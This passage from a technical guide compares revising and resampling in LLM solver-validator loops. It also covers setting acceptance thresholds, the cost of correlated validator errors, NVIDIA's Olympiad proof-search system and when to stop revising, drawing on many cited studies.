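| Rules and routine | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Routine without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| "Verify each action", without the rules or routine | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| General instruction to check the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The loop barely improved the plans when the prompt gave only a general instruction to check, as earlier research would suggest. The weaker prompts also led to fewer calls, because the validator approved plans sooner, including wrong ones.

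The gain from the full prompt is large, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved by more than 20 points on Blocksworld. So a model can check its own plans well if the rules are explicit and the validator follows them step by step. The smaller Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld.

But these figures compare the loop with a single plan, so they don't show that the critiques helped the solver. A loop that used the same validator but replaced each rejected plan with a fresh one might have done as well. A good validator is useful either way, since it can choose among fresh answers as well as criticize an old one.

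### Why revisions repeat old mistakes

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared revised answers with fresh ones on 30 AIME problems and 167 programming problems, using reasoning models including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the revision runs, the model saw either its last answer or all its earlier ones, and the prompt told it either to answer again or to find errors and improve. Fresh answers did better than the same number of revised ones, with the final answer chosen by vote in mathematics and by test results in programming. On AIME, "Please re-answer" worked better than the request to find errors.

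One possible reason is that the vote or the tests are used to choose among fresh answers, while a revision run returns its last answer. Gu and colleagues therefore chose among the answers in each revision run in the same way. This recovered some correct programs that later revisions had broken, but fresh answers still did better. They did better even when a correct answer was always chosen if there was one, so the revision runs must have produced a correct answer on fewer questions.

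Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62.2% of the programs right when given only the problem, and 63.2% when the prompt also contained about 32,000 tokens of unrelated code, so long prompts were not the cause either.

The remaining explanation is that a solver with an old answer in its prompt explores less. Gu and colleagues compared embeddings of the answers. On programming problems, the average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers was 0.88 for fresh attempts and 0.96 for revisions, out of a maximum of 1. In one mathematics example, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row, using the same faulty argument, when the correct answer was 735. In a programming example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although the prompt reported a test failure each time.

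The models also reasoned less when revising. With all its earlier answers in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens on average. Eight revisions could therefore use much less compute than eight fresh answers, so comparing equal numbers of answers favors fresh attempts. The gap might be smaller if both methods used the same number of tokens.

Better feedback made revision as effective as starting afresh for some models. Programming benchmarks usually supply a few public tests and keep the rest hidden for marking. When Gu and colleagues gave the solver errors from the public tests alone, it could get stuck on one failure, or pass those tests and stop with a program that failed the hidden ones. When they included errors from the hidden tests, revision did as well as starting afresh for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not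 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Someone building a solver-validator loop wouldn't have hidden tests to use this way, but the result fits the Blocksworld exception, where revision also did well with specific and reliable feedback.

### When revision allows a longer attempt

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) seems to show the opposite. Sharma and Chopra gave five open models the same token budget for either independent answers or a series of revisions. Revision did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six steps of revision and 30.0% with a vote over six independent answers.

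However, each answer or revision could use at most 4,096 tokens, and a difficult AIME problem can take far more. An independent attempt that reaches the limit is lost, and the next one starts from the beginning. Revisions can continue from earlier work, so six steps allow up to 24,576 tokens on one line of reasoning. The prompt even included the instruction "continue your analysis".

The gains fit this explanation. With six steps, the average advantage of revision across the five models was 24.7 percentage points on AIME 2025 but only 4.0 on GPQA, whose multiple-choice science questions probably need less working. Sharma and Chopra equalized the total number of tokens but not the length of the longest attempt. Their results show that continuing helps when one call is too short, but provide little evidence about revising an answer that the solver had enough tokens to finish.

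### The Huang and Yang pipeline

The same question affects a better-known result. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a loop to write proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One model played every role, without web search or code. The pipeline has six steps:

1. **Solution.** The solver writes a proof. The prompt puts rigor ahead of the final answer and tells the solver to give partial results if it can't complete the proof.
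2. **Self-improvement.** The solver reviews its draft and tries to improve it, before any critique.
3. **Bug report.** The validator checks every step but must not repair anything. It classes each problem as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips whatever depends on it and checks the independent parts. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion and continues.
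4. **Review of the report.** In this optional step, the model re-examines the reported problems and deletes any that are not real.
5. **Correction.** The solver revises the proof using the report. If it disagrees with an objection, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The proof then returns to step 3.
6. **Acceptance or rejection.** The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five checks, and gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

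The pipeline solved five of the six problems (83%) with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives 85.7%, an arithmetical error.) The comparison scores from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, were much lower: 38.1% for GPT-5, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for Grok-4. For each of those scores, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the one it considered best.

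All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt depended on a false claim about where tiles could lie in a grid. Further rounds of criticism don't help if the solver never finds the idea a proof needs.

The two sets of scores measure different things. In *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), two human judges mark each proof and give credit for partial progress, and the project averages the scores of normally four answers per problem. Huang and Yang ran their pipeline repeatedly to get a correct solution and counted the problems it solved, which favors the pipeline because one success in several runs counts in full. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* looked at the best of four answers instead of the average and credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with a complete solution to at least one problem.

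MathArena's test of the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, removes some of these doubts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. Huang and Yang released their code before the contest, so they could not have adjusted it to those problems. The result is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole works, but the comparison was with the model alone, which cost much less to run.

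It is also unclear whether the Olympiad baseline had equal compute. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, 32 solutions could use about 1.05 million tokens, not counting those used to choose among them. A pipeline run with eight rounds of checking, reviewing and correcting takes 24 calls for those rounds, plus seven for the first two steps and five final checks. One run of that length would therefore use about as much compute as the baseline. But Huang and Yang do not report how many runs each problem took or how many tokens they used. They do report that two problems they had first solved with general hints, such as a suggestion to use induction, took more compute to solve without hints.

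Even with equal totals, the reasoning limit would favor the pipeline. Huang and Yang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 tokens on the first draft, and that this was not enough for a typical Olympiad problem. They describe the self-improvement step as giving the model another budget of reasoning tokens, and saw clear improvement at that step, before the validator had found anything. Each of the baseline's 32 solutions had to fit within the limit, so the pipeline could attempt longer arguments than the baseline could.

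Some of the gain must therefore come from the longer attempt, and some probably comes from repeated runs and from the critiques, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes. One test would be to keep the same number of calls but replace the bug reports with an instruction to continue. The critiques may well have helped, since a proof is long enough to have one faulty step and many sound ones, but the headline scores don't prove that they did.

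### Repairing old candidates and adding new ones

A loop can also combine revision with fresh attempts. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) starts with several independent answers, which the validator ranks. If every answer scores poorly, or the validator leaves too many points unresolved, the model uses the validator's findings to write three more answers: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution by a new approach. The code removes duplicates and, for programming problems, any program that fails a public test. The validator then chooses between the original winner and the remaining new answers.

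Keeping the original winner matters because a repair can make it worse. The runner-up and the new approach give the model alternatives when the winner's whole method is wrong. Including them is a sensible response to the lack of exploration that Gu and colleagues found.

The experiments used Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on eight benchmarks. The baseline selected from the original answers using Kwok and colleagues' scoring method. The method beat this baseline in nine of 16 settings, tied in four and lost in three. Most differences were around one percentage point or less, though Qwen gained 4.0 points on GPQA, the largest improvement. The runs don't establish that the differences are statistically significant.

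Each model first wrote five programs for each of 1,055 programming problems. All five failed on 117 problems for Gemma and 215 for Qwen. Choosing among the five programs cannot solve those problems, but the new programs solved 18 of Gemma's (15.38%) and seven of Qwen's (3.26%).

Choosing the final program remained difficult. Gemma's 18 recoveries were offset by 18 problems where the method returned a wrong program even though at least one of the original five was right. Gemma finished with 938 correct programs, as many as perfect selection from the original five would have given. Ordinary selection gave 924, so creating new programs still helped overall.

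Revision may not have caused the recoveries. If a fresh program had a 5% chance of solving one of these hard problems, three fresh programs would include a correct one about 14% of the time, close to Gemma's recovery rate. One of the three new programs was a fresh approach, and the headline figures combine its results with those of the repairs. The new programs could also use up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit for the originals, so the extra length may explain part of the gain here too. Comparing the three new programs with three fresh ones, under the same token limit and selection method, would show whether revision helped.

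### When to revise, resample or mix the two

If an external check can mark answers reliably and a fresh answer has a fair chance of passing, a builder should try resampling first. It is simple, the attempts can run at the same time, and an old mistake can't influence a new answer. If there is no such check but code can compare the answers, as with numbers, majority voting is the baseline that other methods should beat. On ordinary mathematics questions, a self-refinement loop will probably do worse than majority voting that uses the same number of tokens.

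Revising an answer makes more sense than starting afresh when most of the answer is worth keeping and the critique identifies a specific, confirmed error. This is often true of long proofs, plans and large programs. Revision is also useful when a problem needs more reasoning than one call allows, but raising the limit, if possible, is simpler than adding a validator. If the critique doesn't specify what is wrong, starting afresh is usually better.

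For hard problems where neither method is clearly better, combining them is reasonable. The solver can write several fresh answers, repair the most promising ones, and keep the originals as candidates. If a revision repeats the old argument or returns the same program, the next attempt should start without the old answer in the prompt. The right number of fresh answers and repairs depends on the task, and current evidence doesn't support a fixed ratio.

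A builder can test the choice on a saved set of answers that the validator rejected, including any right ones it rejected by mistake. The solver handles each answer in four ways:

| What the solver receives | What the result helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The question alone | The value of a fresh attempt |
| The old answer and an instruction to continue | The value of more room to reason |
| The old answer and a statement that it is wrong | The value of a bare verdict |
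| The old answer and the full critique | The value of the critique's content |

All four methods need the same total number of tokens, including those for the critique, and the same limit on each call. If one method uses fewer tokens per attempt, the builder can use the rest for more attempts. The same external check, vote or validator should then choose the final answer for each method. If the full critique does no better than the bare verdict, the validator doesn't need to write one. If giving the model only the question works best, the loop should resample instead of revising.

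## Setting the rule for accepting an answer

An acceptance rule can require one approval, approval in a majority of several judgments, or approval in all of them. A stricter rule accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones, and one of these errors is usually more harmful than the other.

### What each error costs

A false acceptance ends the search on a wrong answer, but the search continues after a false rejection. The solver may produce another right answer in the next round, and if the loop keeps its rejected answers, it can still return to the one it wrongly rejected.

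A false rejection does much more harm if the loop throws rejected answers away. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that NVIDIA built for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). To reduce checking, they tried giving each first draft three quick judgments and keeping only the best 32. They then replayed this shortcut on problems that the full system had solved in later rounds. In 44% of them, the shortcut discarded the draft that had later become the accepted proof.

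Rejecting correct answers also does a lot of harm when the solver has only one attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed recorded attempts at 492 real software issues, along with a language model's estimate of the chance that each fix was right. Returning one attempt unchecked resolved 32.5% of the issues. Returning it only if the estimate reached 50% resolved 25.1%, because the validator rejected some correct fixes and the solver couldn't try again. The best rule was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. These figures count returning no answer as a failure, the same as returning a wrong one.

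### How persistence gets a wrong answer through

Suppose a validator passes only 2% of wrong answers, and every answer the solver gives to a question is wrong. If the solver makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. After 150 attempts it is about 95%. The loop stops at the first approval, so it returns the first wrong answer that passes.

If the solver is sometimes right, right and wrong answers race to be approved first. As before, p is the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers that pass, and f the false acceptance rate. Each attempt ends the search with a right answer with probability a = pt and with a wrong one with probability b = (1 − p)f. Iyengar gives the chance that a loop of up to N independent attempts returns a right answer:

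chance of a right answer = a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^N)

The expression in the last bracket is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. The fraction a/(a + b) is the share of accepted answers that are right, whatever the value of N. With p at 5%, t at 90% and f at 2%, a is 0.045 and b is 0.019, so the loop is right at most about 70% of the time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average number of attempts before an approval is 1/(a + b), which is about 16 here. False rejections matter even with unlimited attempts because they lower a, which gives wrong answers more chances to pass first.

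When questions differ in difficulty, extra attempts lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right half the time on 500 questions and never right on another 500, with t and f as above. After one attempt at each question, the loop has accepted 225 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 94% are right. After up to 50 attempts at each, it has accepted about 489 right answers and 329 wrong ones, so 60% are right. Nearly all the new errors come from the questions the solver never gets right.

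Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a basic set of tests, then used a more thorough set to judge whether those programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

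Real attempts are not independent. If a solver keeps repeating a mistake the validator always catches, 50 attempts barely improve its chance of acceptance. But a solver that revises in response to critiques might get a wrong answer accepted sooner, since each critique gives the reason for the rejection.

### What repeated votes can do

One defence is to judge each answer several times and accept it only if it passes every time, as in Huang and Yang's rule of five passes. Suppose, as before, that the validator passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and that the solver is right 60% of the time. If the judgments are independent, requiring four passes instead of one raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 82% to 99%, because only 0.8% of wrong answers pass all four judgments. But only 66% of right answers pass all four, so the loop needs about 2.5 attempts and ten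 judgments for each answer it accepts.

A majority vote, by contrast, amplifies whichever verdict is more likely on a single judgment. If a wrong answer is plausible enough to pass one judgment 60% of the time, a majority of nine judgments will pass it 73% of the time. Requiring all nine to pass it cuts that to 1%, but a right answer with a 95% chance of passing each judgment then has only a 63% chance of being accepted.

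Iyengar tested majority voting with eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra judgments didn't help there because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions in GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, nine judgments reduced false acceptances by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, they raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

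Rejecting a proof on any single objection has done better than majority voting. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had GPT-5-mini check a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and reject the proof at the first error it reported. On 1,000 marked solutions to Olympiad problems, this lowered the false acceptance rate from about 34% with a single check to 18%, but raised the false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. Majority voting made almost no difference in their tests.

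Some of those false rejections were the human markers' mistakes. Of 20 proofs that GPT-5 had apparently rejected wrongly, nine contained serious errors that the markers had missed, nine had minor flaws, and only two objections were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Unanimity therefore suits a validator whose objections are usually sound. With a weaker validator, the extra judgments mostly add invented faults, so a cap on false rejections, like OSVerify's, is useful.

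### When the judges miss the same errors

All these calculations assume independent mistakes. Suppose two validators each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. In general, if each misses a share m and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If the validators' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both validators miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of errors. The second validator then catches only 45% of the errors that the first missed, although it catches 90% of errors overall.

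Later judgments help even less, because the errors that remain are the ones judges are most likely to miss. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing a judgment. If those chances follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, then 16 judgments that each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5, would together miss about 0.9%, barely better than the 1% that two independent judgments would miss.

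Adding more votes cannot bring the false acceptance rate below the share of wrong answers whose errors every judge always misses. If that share is 4%, a solver that is right 60% of the time would have at least 16 wrong answers accepted per 1,000, along with at most 600 right ones. A solver that is right 5% of the time would have at least 38 wrong answers accepted per 1,000, along with at most 50 right ones.

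*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a case where the solver and validator made the same mistake. The task was to list every remainder that a certain formula can leave when divided by 32, for all positive whole numbers n. The solver's revised answer listed 11 remainders. The validator checked the same range of n, also found 11, and approved the answer. But the full list has 16, and n = 51 gives one that the solver's list left out. Asking the same validator again would probably have produced the same 11.

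Strong correlations are common even between models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 it was 0.56. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into a number of independent ones:

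effective number of judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the ten open judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges to about 1.4. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the three frontier judges had the most accurate majority vote, 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed group, because independent judges add little if they are often wrong.

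*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. The label counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the supposed errors are debatable.

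Extra judgments can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In one of Han's simulated examples, a judgment passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but a small group of wrong answers passes almost every time, and few right answers do. If there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers at the start, 79% of accepted answers are right after five judgments. After 20, only 62% are, because the judgments have rejected most of the right answers but few of the wrong ones in that small group.

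### NVIDIA's system for the 2026 Olympiad

NVIDIA's Olympiad system shows how a strict rule works in a full search. It uses three checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. GA is the general release. NVIDIA trained SFT further on examples of writing and checking proofs, and trained RL by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The system uses no formal proof checker, tools or internet access. For each problem, it works as follows:

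1. The three checkpoints write 384 proofs, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies.
2. RL and SFT each judge every proof eight times. A judgment scores 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors.
3. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are valid and all score 1.
4. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs so far, adds up to eight critiques to each, and has the checkpoints write 192 revisions. These go through the same check.
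5. The search ends after a round with an accepted proof, or after eight rounds.
6. If more than one checkpoint has produced an accepted proof, all three checkpoints mark the finalists out of 7, with 48 judgments for each, and the system submits the one with the highest average. If no proof passed, it submits the highest-scoring one it has.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the system on 30 development problems. They also ran each checkpoint alone, having it write 128 proofs per round and judge each proof up to 64 times. A proof was accepted only if it received at least 60 valid judgments and all of them were favourable. The table shows how many problems had an accepted proof by the end of each round.

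| Round | GA alone | RL alone | SFT alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 8 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 25 |

The full system wrote three times as many first-round proofs as any single checkpoint, so its lead does not come from the mixture alone. It barely improved after round two, while the single checkpoints kept improving for several more rounds.

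Moshkov and colleagues checked how many accepted proofs were right using three models from other companies: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each model marked the proofs out of 7 without a reference solution. If the three marks were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, the models read each other's assessments and marked again. Of the full system's 25 accepted proofs, 23 scored 7, one scored 6 because of a small formal slip, and one scored 0.

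In the jury's running totals, the 24 proofs accepted by round three had 167 points between them. The total stayed at 167 when the 25th was accepted in round six, so that was the bad proof, which scored 0. By then, the system had made up to 1,344 attempts at that problem. If all 1,344 were wrong, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one would be 74%.

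The single checkpoints show the same pattern, except for SFT, whose 21 accepted proofs all scored full marks. The last proof that RL accepted, in round eight, added only 1 point, and the last that GA accepted added 3. These are single cases, but they are what one would expect from persistence, and they suggest that late acceptances deserve more suspicion than early ones.

### The audit of 300 proofs

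Moshkov and colleagues then compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from the full system's run: the 25 accepted proofs and 275 others chosen to cover the range of scores. The jury gave full marks to 123 proofs, which counted as correct, and lower marks to the other 177. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judges | Votes needed | False acceptance | False rejection | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
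|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 | 56 |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 | 22 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 | 8 |
| GA and SFT | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% | 30 | 6 |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 | 2 |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% | 21 | 2 |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 | 30 |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 | 45 |

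NVIDIA's rule accepted a proof only if the RL and SFT models voted for it unanimously. This rejected four out of five correct proofs, which was tolerable because a rejected proof kept its high average score, so the solver could still revise it or the system could submit it at the end. Allowing two dissenting votes accepted 27 more correct proofs but also 28 more wrong ones, raising the false acceptance rate from 1.1% to 17.0%.

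An extra judge helped only when it rejected wrong proofs that the others had accepted. SFT alone accepted eight wrong proofs. RL rejected six of them, while GA, the most lenient judge, rejected only two. Adding GA to RL and SFT led to the rejection of two more correct proofs and no more wrong ones. A builder should therefore choose an extra judge by how many of the wrong answers still being accepted it would reject, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

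The rates apply only to this set, which has an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs. It includes every proof the strict rule accepted but only a sample of the rest, so on the full pool the looser rules would have accepted more proofs, both correct and wrong. Another weakness is that the labels came from other models. If NVIDIA's judges and the jury both accepted a wrong proof, the audit counted it as a correct acceptance.

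### What the strict rule missed

The proof that scored 0 relied on a false claim that rearranging the columns of a grid left the problem unchanged, and a counterexample refuted its final answer. Yet this proof and the one that scored 6 had each passed all 24 judgments, eight from each checkpoint. No voting threshold could have rejected these two proofs without also rejecting all the correct ones.

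The official contest results showed that NVIDIA's judges and the outside jury both overrated two of the system's proofs. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA's judges had estimated about 32 points, as did the jury when it marked the proofs afterwards, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Agreement between the two sets of models was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, even though they came from different companies.

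The acceptance rule seems to have worked in the contest. The system stopped searching on the four problems that earned full marks but continued on Problems 3 and 6 until time ran out, so it apparently never accepted a proof of either. It submitted its best rejected proofs for those two problems. If it had submitted only accepted proofs, it would have scored 28 points and missed the gold medal.

### Choosing the threshold

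The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −C, and no answer 0. Returning an answer is then worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above C/(1 + C). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 80% when it does four times as much.

In the audit counts, the best rule for RL and SFT changes with C, the weight given to each wrong proof accepted. Each value is the number of right proofs accepted minus C times the number of wrong proofs accepted.

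| Votes needed | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 23 | 21 | 15 | −1 |
| 14 of 16 | 50 | 20 | −70 | −310 |
| 12 of 16 | 85 | 40 | −95 | −455 |
| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring twelve votes is the best of these rules until accepting a wrong proof does about 1.4 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Above that ratio, requiring unanimity is better, and above a ratio of 11.5 it is better to accept nothing. The upper limit is very uncertain because it is based on only two wrong proofs. The table also treats each proof as the only attempt. If the search can continue after a rejection, the case for requiring unanimity is stronger.

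A limit on false acceptances has to cover the whole search. Keeping the chance of a false acceptance below 5% over 50 wrong attempts requires a rate of about 0.1% per attempt. Showing that directly would take about 3,000 wrong answers with none accepted. An easier test is to run the complete loop on questions the solver is known to fail and count the searches that end in an acceptance. If none of 60 searches does, the builder can be about 95% confident that the rate per search is below 5%.

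*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for deciding how many checks an answer needs. Each passed check multiplies a score by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check would pass a false claim. The answer is rejected if it fails any check and accepted once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ. If q is 30% for every check and δ is 1%, four passes are enough, since (1/0.3)^4 is about 123, above the required 100. But q has to hold for false claims that have already passed the earlier checks, so for the two correlated validators above, q is 10% for the first and 55% for the second.

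A builder can estimate the correlation by judging each of the solver's wrong answers twice. Suppose that of 200 wrong answers, 20 pass in each round of judging and 11 pass in both. Then m is 10% and the share passing both is 5.5%, so the correlation is 0.5. With a correlation this high, a different model or an external check will probably help more than further votes from the same judge. Finding a floor takes many more judgments per answer. In Han's simulations, five judgments per answer could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 could.

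The threshold also needs resetting whenever the solver changes. Iyengar used 19 models to score wrong answers from two Llama solvers, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 scoring models passed the larger solver's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did so, about as many as would be expected by chance.

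### When to return "no answer"

The loop should return "no answer" when it reaches its limit without accepting an answer, unless a doubtful answer is better than none. At the Olympiad, a weak proof could earn partial credit and a wrong one lost no points, so submitting the best rejected proof made sense. On the development problems, the five best rejected proofs added 21 points to the total. For a tax calculation or a security fix, the same policy could do damage. If the loop does return a rejected answer, it should label it as rejected so the user doesn't mistake it for a validated result.

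The limit on attempts should be lower when a wrong answer does more harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave their programming loops one point for a right program, zero for no program and a penalty for a wrong one. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the score ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. Those models are old, and a stronger solver or a better check would justify more attempts.

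When a software error prevents a validator from checking an answer, the loop should record the error separately from rejections and run the check again. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of proof search with several models, describes a proof that three validators appeared to reject. Two had found mathematical faults, but the third had returned only a software error, which the code stored as a rejection. Refusing the proof was the safe choice, but if every validator had failed in this way, the loop would have reported "no answer" even though none of them had checked the proof.

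## When to stop revising, and how loops drift

When no answer passes, the builder has to decide how many more rounds to run and which version to return. More rounds can improve an answer, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and the builder can often tell which from the log.

### Four patterns in a log

The table shows four made-up logs. In each, the loop accepts an answer only if the validator scores it at least 9 out of 10, so it runs to its limit of five revisions. Three are for the bakery problem, where the right answer is 73, and the fourth is for a summary of a long report.

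| Pattern | First answer and five revisions | Validator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early gain, then nothing | 63, 73, 73, 73, 73, 73 | 4, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Same wrong answer | 63, 63, 63, 63, 63, 63 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Switching | 63, 73, 83, 73, 83, 83 | 4, 7, 6, 7, 8, 8 |
| Drift | Six versions of the summary | 6.0, 7.2, 7.8, 8.3, 8.6, 8.7 |

A loop can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one. Switching between answers is easier to recognize, because an earlier answer returns after a different one. Drift is the hardest to recognize, because the loop's scores rise just as they would if the output were improving. Distinguishing drift from real improvement takes a measurement that the loop isn't using.

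### How quickly the gains run out

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing programming tools and a simple baseline loop with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs. The first repair always brought the largest improvement, and the first three or four brought most of the total.

Three repairs are not enough for every loop, though. By the third repair, one tool had achieved about 97% of its ten-repair gain, compared with 77% for the baseline and 67% for another tool. These are rough estimates, calculated by compounding the average improvements.

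The early gain also depends on how good the first answer was. With one tool, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests that the program had to pass, and by 871% when it didn't. Most of the larger gain came from information that could have gone into the first prompt.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts on four sets of programming problems. The first attempt brought 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed, so stopping there would have lost nearly half the gain. But the results of the first attempt predicted well which programs would eventually recover. After that attempt, the share of tests passed was 46 percentage points higher for those programs than for the others.

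Repair was 36 times as likely to fix a failed program if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. In those cases, a loop that drew several first answers would already have a passing program to return. Repair was therefore least likely to work when no first attempt had passed, which is when it was most needed.

Gains also ran out quickly in *GIER* (2025), which tested self-refinement on tasks that involve finding evidence in a text. For scientific claims, the amount of relevant evidence the model found rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. The model's verdicts on the claims were no more accurate at the end than at the start. For questions about privacy policies, the model found more of the relevant sentences each round but also included more irrelevant ones, so a builder who tracked only the relevant ones would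 have kept revising.

Reasoning models may benefit from more rounds of revision than other models. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over the rounds, while models without reasoning training levelled off early. A round limit chosen for an older solver may therefore be too low for a reasoning model that replaces it. The models in the study often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but had more trouble with faulty logic.

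### Repeating an answer and going in circles

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, many of the programs that never recovered did not change at all. The model returned the same wrong program on all ten attempts in about 38% of these cases when the prompt contained only the latest critique, and in about 49% when it contained the full history of attempts.

Including the history did not raise the recovery rate, though a builder might expect it to help the solver avoid its old mistakes. On the hardest problems, which came from programming competitions, it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a solver explores less when its old answers are in the prompt.

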